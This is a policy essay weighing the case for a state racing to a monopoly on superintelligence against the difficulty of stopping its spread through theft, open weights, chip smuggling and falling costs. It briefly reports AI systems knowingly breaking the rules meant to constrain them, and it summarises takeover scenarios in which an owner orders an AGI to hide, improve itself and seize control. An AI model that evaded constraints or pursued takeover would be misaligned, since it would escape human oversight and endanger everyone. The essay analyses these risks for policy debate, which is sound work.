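# Racing for a monopoly on superintelligence when its spread is hard to control

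## The question and the argument for racing

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence (AI) that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, and whoever does may struggle to keep it to themselves. Software is easy to copy, rivals can steal it or discover the same methods, and the computing power needed for a given result keeps getting cheaper. Some people conclude that a state, in practice the United States, should try to build superintelligence first and then use the power it brings to stop everyone else from building it.

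The argument treats the fear that superintelligence will spread as a reason to build it sooner, which sounds odd but isn't absurd. Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming anyway, and that a world with fifty owners of it would not last long, may well prefer a world with one. To judge whether that preference supports racing, we have to ask whether racing would serve the interests of the state that does it, and whether it could be right when most of the people who would bear the risks live elsewhere and have no say.

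### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is far more capable than that, but it might arrive soon after AGI. If AI does more and more AI research, progress could accelerate rapidly, in what researchers call an intelligence explosion.

People in this debate do not consistently distinguish AGI from superintelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, urged a race to AGI in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), but its definition of AGI starts with systems as good as humans and ends with systems that "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. The distinction matters in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which focuses on superintelligence because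 the advantage from AGI might go to whichever country spreads it best through its economy, whoever invented it, and other states might have time to keep up.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and power large enough to dominate all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an advantage sufficient for "complete world domination". A state or project has a monopoly on superintelligence if it has superintelligence and can keep all others from getting it. A decisive strategic advantage would be the most likely way to get a monopoly, but a state could gain that advantage and never establish one because of moral scruples or indecision.

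Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, companies, groups or individuals. Nonproliferation is the effort to prevent that spread through agreements, controls on inputs or force.

Racing means acting mainly to reach a level of AI before rivals do, at some cost to safety. A country that merely invests heavily in AI is not racing. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) infer that a racer's priorities are to avoid anything that slows its own development and to try to slow everyone else's. They add that a race needs a finish line, which for AI would be a decisive strategic advantage. Countries compete over economic growth, but there is no "GDP race" because no level of GDP ends the competition.

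### The argument in six premises

Advocates of racing rarely set out their argument step by step. The closest to a full statement is *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the long essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. The reconstruction below draws on that chapter and on the argument's critics.

1. Superintelligence is feasible soon.
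2. Unless someone holds a monopoly on it, it will spread.
3. Wide spread would be disastrous, and so would a monopoly in a rival's hands.
4. The first state to build it could stop the others.
5. The racing state would keep control of its superintelligence and use it tolerably.
6. No safer course would do as well.

Therefore the state should race.

Premise 1 is easier to believe in December 2026 than it was when Aschenbrenner wrote. AI agents now do a crucial part of the engineering that goes into new AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this as arguably the early stage of an intelligence explosion, and also points to systems that knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations puts superintelligence three to five years away if performance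 keeps rising predictably with scale, as many leaders of the top laboratories expect, though other researchers doubt it. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimated dates have quickly moved earlier since then.

Premise 2 is missing from most public versions of the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it gives a decisive strategic advantage to whoever controls it while competitors do not, national security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other actor is racing or likely to. None of these is about general spread, because the worry is about China.

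Premise 2 turns an argument for not losing the race into an argument for a monopoly. If the danger were a single rival, keeping level with that rival or striking a deal with it might be enough. But parity with China would not stop dozens of governments, and eventually terrorist groups, from getting superintelligence too. Preventing that would require one state, or several acting together, to be able to stop everyone else.

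Aschenbrenner holds both halves of premise 3. He fears that the spread of superintelligence will give rogue states and terrorists new means of mass killing. North Korea already has a biological weapons programme, which may now be limited by the ability of a small circle of scientists. He also fears that a rival with a monopoly could rule permanently, because a ruler with an obedient robotic army and police would not have to worry about coups and revolts as past dictators did.

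The essay supports premise 4 with the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition was roughly 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology, and Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years on superintelligence to matter as much, and thinks it could even let the leader find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the analogy leaves the hardest case, a nuclear-armed enemy, to conjecture. Katzke and Futerman write that the premise holds only if the jump in military capability is extremely rapid or discontinuous and undermines a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. If the gains were gradual, other states could keep pace or intervene.

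Premises 2 and 4 are in tension because the more easily superintelligence spreads, the stronger the reason to want a monopoly and the harder it is to hold one. Both can be true only if the first state to build superintelligence gains the power to stop others faster than its models and methods leak. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought the leak was severe. He expected China to steal the key algorithms or the trained model itself unless American laboratories greatly improved their security, and then perhaps to win by taking less care. On that view, a fast but insecure American effort would speed up China's progress.

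Premise 5 contains a technical claim and a political one. The technical claim is that the state would avoid loss of control, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Aschenbrenner admits the risk is extreme and hopes to manage it by gaining a lead big enough to use part of it for safety work. The political claim is about the people in charge, and even perfect obedience from the AI would not show that it is true.

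Premise 6 is comparative. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because states would have a strong incentive to cheat. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, a state could gain that lead through a secret crash programme, and every party to the treaty would know it.

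The premises don't have to be certain for racing to make sense. If losing would be bad enough, a state might reasonably race with a one-in-three chance of getting the monopoly. But the argument then depends almost entirely on premise 6, because those odds only look attractive compared with worse alternatives.

### Self-interest and morality

Racing is prudentially rational if it serves the actor's own interests, given what the actor can know. It is morally justified if it is defensible when the interests of everyone affected count.

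The prudential version needs all six premises, but three of them only in a narrow form. Spread or a rival's monopoly must be disastrous for the racing state (premise 3). That state must keep control of its AI, and its own people must find the result tolerable (premise 5). There must be no safer course that would serve the state equally well (premise 6). Premises 1, 2 and 4, which concern technology and power, are the same in both versions.

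The moral version requires more. Under premise 3, the racer's monopoly must be much better for the world than what would otherwise happen. Under premise 5, the use of that power must be tolerable to foreigners who could not resist it and did not choose it. Under premise 6, the risks the race imposes on them must also count. It also needs a seventh premise, that a state may do what winning and enforcing a monopoly would take, which might include using force against countries that have attacked nobody.

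Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore treat the self-interested version as the less demanding one, and think their objections to it also defeat the moral version. That seems right for the argument as its advocates make it, though in principle a state could have a duty to the world to race even if racing greatly harmed its own citizens. Aschenbrenner offers something like a moral case, and it is more modest than his chapter title suggests. He fears dictators with superintelligence because he doubts that we know the right values, and trusts competition and the correction of errors. That reasoning is in tension with a monopoly, which removes the competitors.

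### A lead or a monopoly

Many apparent arguments for a monopoly are really arguments for a lead. A country with a lead is ahead of others who also have the technology. It can sell to them, publish some of its work, set the standards they follow, and lose the lead later without catastrophe. A monopolist needs some way to stop everyone else from getting the technology for as long as the danger lasts. Katzke and Futerman observed in late 2024 that the dominant aim in American politics was still a general technological advantage over China, which could be pursued without racing to superintelligence.

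The essay *Winning Arms Races* asks people who want to win what the winner would do next. It might hack Chinese AI programmes, seek approval for air strikes, or share the technology in exchange for China's cooperation. Or it might do nothing and enjoy a year of very fast growth until the rival systems arrive, in which case that year is all it would gain from the race. *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a harsher outcome, in which the first country or countries to build superintelligence forbid it to everyone else, by force if necessary. The post contrasts this with nuclear nonproliferation, which limits the means of destruction, whereas a monopoly on superintelligence would limit "the means of invention itself".

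### Who has argued for racing, and who against

Of the prominent advocates, Aschenbrenner comes closest to wanting a monopoly, though it would belong to an American-led alliance of democracies. The plan is to build a lead of perhaps two years and then, once China can see that it will lose, offer it noninterference in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a nonproliferation regime. American military power would back the regime, as it backs the one for nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner (2024) also predicted some form of US government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He has since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, which is a possible conflict of interest but doesn't make the argument wrong.

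The USCC made a blunter recommendation in November 2024. It asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies and a top-priority defence rating for what the project needs. The stated goal is "U.S. AGI leadership", but the recommendation does not cover how, or whether, the United States would then stop anyone else from acquiring AGI. In an interview with Axios, *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken called it "critical for the United States to be the first mover" and left the details to the executive branch.

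The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025 uses the most martial language, but its policies are the least monopolistic. It opens with a race for "global dominance", and in a preamble quoted by Computer Weekly, President Trump called for dominance "unquestioned and unchallenged". Yet the policies include exporting American AI to allies and encouraging open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. A government trying to keep the most powerful AI to itself would do neither. The plan also tightens export controls on chips to hold China back, but the lead it describes is built on wide adoption. Staff at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, annotated the plan in *Noteworthy* (2025), and one of them, Vivek Chilukuri, saw a tension between talking of dominance and asking allies to build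 on American technology.

The rhetoric is still heated. Rendall and colleagues report that Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in 2026. But they doubt that either the US or the Chinese government is consistently racing, and cite Washington's decision to let Nvidia's powerful H200 chips go to China under certain conditions.

The main opponents of racing accept parts of the argument for it. Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would bring decisive military advantage, but conclude that for this reason a race is likely to lead to war, loss of control or the end of liberal democracy in the winning state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum hold that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, because it raises catastrophic risks for benefits that may not materialise, while cooperation and deterrence remain available. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former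 Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang want to make it harder for terrorists to get dangerous AI. But they want the great powers to deter one another from seeking dominance, because officials afraid of falling behind might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control".

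## Why the spread of superintelligence may be hard to stop

The argument for a monopoly depends on the claim that superintelligence would otherwise spread. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so the evidence comes from today's most capable AI, which spreads through independent development, theft, open publication, smuggled chips and falling cost. Governments can control some of these channels much better than others.

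### Independent development

A country with enough good researchers and enough chips can build advanced AI without stealing anything. Much of the science is public, and seeing that something works spares a rival the hardest part of the research, which is finding out whether it can be done.

Katzke and Futerman expect the first superintelligence project to need so many resources that only states with leading laboratories, data centres and chip plants could attempt it. Those states are the United States and its allies, and perhaps China. This list covers only the first project, and later ones would probably be cheaper.

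Chinese companies are already interested in AI that improves itself, which could set off an intelligence explosion. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The post gives the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If that's right, they may be moving toward superintelligence without having decided to build it.

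Governments can do little to stop ideas from spreading, so the United States tries to limit access to hardware. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is a guess by an official with a policy to defend. Still, China's shortage of chips is the best reason to think that its independent progress can be slowed at all.

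### Theft of models and methods

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Whoever copies the file gets the result of the training without paying for it, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Methods are even easier to take, since an employee can memorize the important idea. A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in, by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers.

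The control here is security inside the laboratories, which includes giving few people access to the weights, limiting how much data can leave the network, and checking staff. It is hard to know how well these measures work, because successful spies don't reveal what they took. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a US government project might be run, claims that "All of our frontier labs are almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. Outsiders can't check this, and "penetrated" could mean anything from an informant in the sales team to a stolen copy of the best model. The claim is consistent with the fear of Chinese theft in *Situational Awareness*.

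A stolen superintelligence would help some thieves much more than others. A state with large data centres could run many copies and use them to develop a successor. A terrorist group with a few dozen chips would get much less out of it, at least at first. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any national advantage short-lived, which is as much a problem for a would-be monopolist as for anyone else.

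### Open-weight models

Publishing the weights is the most complete form of spread, because nobody can take them back, whatever the developer or a government later decides.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The real gap is wider, since the leading laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. Even so, anyone determined and with good hardware will soon be able to do with an open-weight model almost everything the public can do with a closed model today. If this pattern continued up to superintelligence, superintelligence would be freely available within a year or two of its invention.

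Open publication might not last, because developers choose to publish and governments can forbid it. Neither superpower has wanted to forbid it so far. The US encourages open-weight models. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China has been courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. But on 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts whatever is already public through open-source releases or papers, and gives open-source exports a simpler licence. China's commerce ministry said most AI technology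 would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the draft would not close the channel itself but would set up a licensing office that could, and until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance. A government that came to see an open superintelligence as a danger to itself would then already have a way to block it. But someone would have to recognise the dangerous model before its release, and missing one would be enough to let it spread.

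### Chips and smuggling

Running a stolen or published model still takes chips, and so does training a model with a rediscovered method. Chips are physical objects that few factories can make and customs officers can seize, which is why American policy relies so heavily on controlling them.

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025 President Trump loosened the ban, saying his administration would license Nvidia's H200, which is one tier below the best. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen advanced chip export controls* defended it on the grounds that AI progress had plateaued and that strict controls might fail anyway while shutting American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.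 But progress did not plateau, and because the defence explicitly depended on superintelligence being far off, the progress of 2026 makes it closer to a case for tight controls.

The loosening of export controls seems to have led to few chip sales. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that there had been a "paucity of orders" because the Chinese were building their own supply. The lack of orders serves the purpose of the controls only in the short run, because export controls have less effect on a country as it replaces foreign chips with its own.

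Smuggling is the more familiar way for chips to get past export controls. The main case in autumn 2026 concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Investigators suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. Singapore has confirmed that it is investigating possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and perhaps onwards, and Malaysia is looking into whether importers sent chips on to other countries. Nobody has yet established how many chips reached China, if any did. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November after scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November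 (NPR, *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia*, 2026). On 3 December, Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

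The Megaspeed case matters here more for its length than for its dollar figure, because two years is a long time to spend on one company if a few months' lead on superintelligence would be decisive. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) relays the government's account that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police the following month, when Nvidia also stopped selling to the company. The case was still open in November 2026, when Bessent complained that Commerce had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, the government put diplomacy ahead of the control when the control was needed.

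Under the old rules, Chinese companies didn't need to smuggle American chips. They could rent them in a third country and use them over the internet, because the controls covered shipping chips but not using them. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to close this gap with a new rule. Its export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop anyone from getting round the existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries (BIS, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and similar countries must now identify their end users. Data centres, foreign chip plants and exporters must check who their customers are and who owns or controls them, even indirectly. Sellers also need new licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of diversion.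 Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence.

It is too early to say whether the rule works. It relies on cloud companies to identify customers who hide behind shell companies, and the cloud companies lose business each time they succeed. Tang reports that the House has passed a bill on remote access, and that senators have proposed having the Commerce Department track individual chips and forcing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers. These proposals are still pending, and they suggest what the current controls lack. Export controls probably make large-scale training in China slower and more expensive, but they were never designed to stop anyone from getting a few hundred chips.

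### Falling cost

A few hundred chips may eventually be enough. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. That is, developers can reach the same level of capability each year with about a sixth of the training computation they needed the year before. If a model took C operations to train, then after t years an equally capable one takes

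C / 6^t.

The number of operations required falls sixfold each year, so after three years it has fallen by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216. A model that needed 10^26 operations, about the scale of a frontier model, would then need about 4.6 × 10^23.

An Nvidia H100 chip sustains roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. At that rate, the original run would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. Three years later, about 134 of the same chips could produce the same result in the same time. A government can find a site with 29,000 chips from its power consumption alone, but 134 chips could fit in a room in an office block, and many companies and universities could afford them. Cheaper and faster chips would lower the price further, because the sixfold figure doesn't include hardware improvements.

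The estimate comes from placing many models and tests on a single scale of capability, then comparing how much computation equally capable models needed at different dates. It therefore covers only the past few years and only abilities that benchmarks can measure. It also counts only the operations used in training, leaving out failed experiments and the computation needed to run the model afterwards, which might be large for a superintelligence.

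The larger doubt is whether followers would share in the efficiency gains. They have caught up cheaply partly because they could read papers, download open models and train on the output of better ones. If a state kept its methods secret, outsiders would have to find the efficiencies themselves, and their costs might fall much more slowly than the leader's. Some efficiencies may also appear only at very large scale, where small developers never work. But AI now does part of the research, and could push the rate well above sixfold a year. Nobody has a good basis for predicting which rate will hold. The 216-fold drop would take nearly eight years if costs fell twofold a year, but only about two years and four months if they fell tenfold.

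### Why agreements are hard

Since no unilateral control fully stops the spread, the obvious alternative is for the main powers to agree on limits and verify compliance. Such agreements are uncommon even for ordinary weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020), which Katzke and Futerman build on, attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who visits a base to count missiles also learns where they are and how well they are guarded. A treaty needs enough transparency to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, so there is no treaty even if both sides would like to spend less on weapons.

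*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, ties the trade-off to two features of technologies that have both civilian and military uses. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell the military use from the civilian one. When the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is integration, or how deeply the technology runs through a country's economy and armed forces. When it is used widely, inspectors who look closely also see much of the rest of the economy and armed forces. Arms control works best when the two uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is confined to a few places.

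AI in general is close to the worst case on both counts. The same model can write marketing copy and plan cyberattacks, and banks, hospitals and defence ministries all use such models. Rendall and colleagues add that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that tests of a system's capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A treaty limiting AI capabilities would need the two sides to agree on a measurement that scientists can't yet make reliably.

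Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but deny it for superintelligence. A project to build superintelligence would need the largest data centres and identifiable chips, which would set it apart from most civilian work. Since superintelligence doesn't exist, nothing in the economy depends on it. Inspectors could therefore watch for it without seeing much else, as long as states kept their big training sites separate from the computers that run their military AI.

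This argument has some merit, but it was more convincing in 2024. The companies with the largest data centres use them to build commercial products, and the next one may be a step towards superintelligence. A permitted training run and a forbidden one look the same from outside. Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that their case would weaken if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms made the runs much smaller. A 216-fold drop in the size of the runs over three years meets the second condition.

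### The case that control is feasible

Controls can be useful even if they don't catch everything. Satellites can detect a large data centre while it is still under construction, along with its power lines and cooling. Very few companies can make the chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes most of the best AI chips. A regime that counted chips as they left the factory would therefore have few factories to watch. Katzke and Futerman would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips, so that a cheat would have to evade all of them at once.

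They also argue that verification need not be perfect. They model the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and racing if the other races. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. A side that races against a restrained rival gets 2, and the rival gets 0. If p is the probability that the other side is restrained, restraint is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is the better choice whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent, so a state that is only 15 per cent confident in its rival's restraint should still hold back.

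The numbers are made up, and the conclusion depends on the value of racing alone against a restrained rival. If that value were 9 instead of 2, p would have to exceed one half. If it were above 10, each side would do better by racing whatever the other did, so confidence in the rival's restraint would give neither side a reason to hold back. How good verification has to be therefore depends on how tempting it is to win alone, which in turn depends on how likely the winner is to survive.

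Satellites can give perhaps a year's warning if a cheat builds a new data centre, but none if it uses an existing one. To detect cheating in an existing data centre, inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing, and the tools for this are immature. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises a long RAND study that urges the United States to build technology for verifying possible agreements and to get a better view of computing power at home and abroad. RAND argues that nobody knows which policy will turn out best, so the government should invest now to keep its options open. That seems sensible whatever one thinks of racing, and it also implies that a well-verified treaty isn't possible today.

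### What Trump and Xi said in November 2026

Political will has been as scarce as technology, but the US and Chinese governments have made some progress. In September 2026 they held their first dialogue on AI, and their leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They still disagreed in public. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent said more specifically that both sides wanted a human involved before any major military operation. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little.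 In *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, Ordoñez (2026) found few actual results.

Even read generously, these statements concern how armies use AI. None of them limits who may build superintelligence or provides for verification. Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead, and the tighter chip rule had come out only days earlier. The meetings do show that the two governments can discuss the subject at the highest level while competing hard. Aschenbrenner's dismissal of a treaty as "fanciful" gave little reason to expect this. On 16 November the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, also warned that AI in an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival, though it did not call for slowing down. A government whose ruling party publishes such warnings has at least one motive for restraint that doesn't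 depend on trusting Washington.

### Three meanings of "poor prospects"

People who say that nonproliferation is unlikely to succeed may mean different things, and the case for a monopoly depends on which they mean.

They may mean that the great powers won't agree. The United States and China would then both press on towards superintelligence, but they could still keep it from everyone else. Washington and Moscow did much the same with nuclear weapons in the 1960s, when they were bitter rivals but neither wanted thirty nuclear states. Small countries and terrorists would be a manageable problem, and the main reason left to seek a monopoly would be to beat China. Supporters of a monopoly would have to show that parity with China is worse than the risks of trying to prevent it.

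Or they may mean that nobody can control small actors, because the cost falls until a hundred chips and a downloaded file are enough. In that case, neither a treaty with China nor a lead over it would help much. Unless societies could adapt to widespread superintelligence, somebody would have to find and stop every small project on Earth. This is the strongest motive for a monopoly, but it also gives the monopolist the hardest task, because it would have to police office blocks in two hundred countries. It's far from obvious that one state would do this better than several states together.

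The remaining possibility, which fits the present evidence best, is that control works only for some years. Chip controls and secrecy can delay the spread of superintelligence, but falling costs eventually overcome both. This makes a monopoly less urgent, because the delay can be used for safety research and for building defences against the weapons that widespread superintelligence would make possible. A state that still wanted a monopoly would need it only until those defences were ready, which is easier than holding one forever. But racing uses up the time available for this work. It also shortens the delay, because the racer's discoveries, once they leak, help others build superintelligence sooner.

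## Why uncontrolled spread could make a monopoly attractive

If controls fail, or work only for some years, dozens of states, companies and groups may end up with superintelligence. This is a reason to prefer a monopoly only if a single one of these holders could do damage that everyone else together could neither prevent nor survive. In that case, each new holder adds to the danger, even if most of them behave well. Kitchen knives don't meet this condition. Billions of people own them, but a government monopoly is unnecessary because the police and neighbours can contain any single owner.

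### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known version of this claim is about technology in general and comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy, and that nobody can uninvent a technology.

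Bostrom illustrates this with a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard couldn't persuade colleagues to keep the method secret without telling them about it. The government could close the physics departments, but some of the dismissed physicists would guess why, and foreign scientists would discover the method on their own. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, governments might confiscate glass and batteries and raid private homes after the first cities were destroyed. Threats of punishment wouldn't be enough, because among millions of people a few, whom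 Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy a city even if they died doing it.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

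Bostrom considers four remedies and finds two of them weak. Halting technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing dangerous inventions relative to protective ones can buy time. Changing people's motives would help little, because one person with a powerful enough weapon could cause a catastrophe. Halving the number of people willing to do so might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. The other two remedies are extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the feeds, and officers respond to suspicious activity. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. It could also help a tyranny last forever, and Bostrom doesn't say whether the protection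 would be worth that risk.

The paper mentions the link to monopoly only briefly, near the end. For the purposes of the hypothesis, it would "theoretically" be enough if one superpower, or an international body, became powerful enough to impose a solution on everyone else in a dire emergency. But a state with the only superintelligence would not necessarily be able to police the world. It could still miss a small laboratory that was making a pathogen with ordinary tools.

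Part of Bostrom's paper counts against racing. Some technologies are dangerous because they give powerful states a reason to do something terrible, even if only two or three states have them. In 1942 Edward Teller, a Manhattan Project physicist, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations showed that it wouldn't. Bostrom asks what the project's leaders would have done if the calculations had given a 1 per cent chance of ignition and they had needed ten more years of study to be sure. They might have gone ahead because they feared the Nazis would get a monopoly. A race to superintelligence would put governments in much the same position, so anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously should worry about the race as well as the spread.

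### Many owners of obedient AI

In Seth Herd's LessWrong post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, ambition and fear lead the people who control superintelligent AI to disaster, even if they aren't nihilists. Herd supposes that researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what its developers want, at least well enough that AI obeys the people in charge of it. Herd expects the first projects to aim for obedience because it is probably easier than giving AI good values of its own, and because the people who run such projects like power.

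Herd doubts that the first owners of AGI would stop everyone else from building it. If progress is gradual, early AGI wouldn't be capable of an engineering breakthrough that stopped them. Its owners would have to hack into rival projects and then watch for new ones indefinitely, which might fail or lead to nuclear war, and they might not dare to try. In Herd's scenario, AGI that can improve itself therefore spreads. Eventually somebody orders theirs to hide, improve itself and take over, and whoever does this first and most ruthlessly probably wins. The AGI could build automated factories underground, or far from Earth if necessary, and develop weapons there until one would work. Better network security wouldn't prevent this, because the preparations would happen outside the networks.

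Herd describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer mutual restraint to mutual attack. Here the number of players keeps growing and the game is played only once. Many owners would surely prefer a rich and peaceful world to a gamble on ruling a ruined one, which makes their situation a trust dilemma instead. The argument still holds, because among fifty owners, one who wants to rule, or who becomes convinced that another is about to strike, is enough to destroy the peace.

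One reader of the post found a conflict between two steps of its argument. If the first attacker wins permanently, then the first builder could have attacked early and stopped the spread. If the first builder couldn't do that, a later attacker probably couldn't either, and new rivals would appear after the attack. Someone replied that an attack might be possible but bloody, so decent owners would hold off until a worse one attacked. That seems right, but it limits the argument to cases where an attack would be bloody enough to deter the first owner but would still tempt the worst one.

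Other readers doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biology, or thought that more owners would strengthen deterrence because an aggressor would face all the others at once. After the discussion, Herd concluded that the world might survive a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, "but not indefinitely". Herd hopes that the first governments to have advanced AGI will see the danger, declare a moratorium on further projects, use their AI to enforce it, and share the benefits widely. That would create a cartel of a few governments rather than a monopoly for the winner of a race.

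### The pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that the first developer to build safe AI must also stop everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well, followed by weaker and weaker ones. He calls an action drastic enough to stop them all a "pivotal act". His usual example is burning every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He uses it to show roughly how much power a pivotal act would take, and doesn't recommend doing it.

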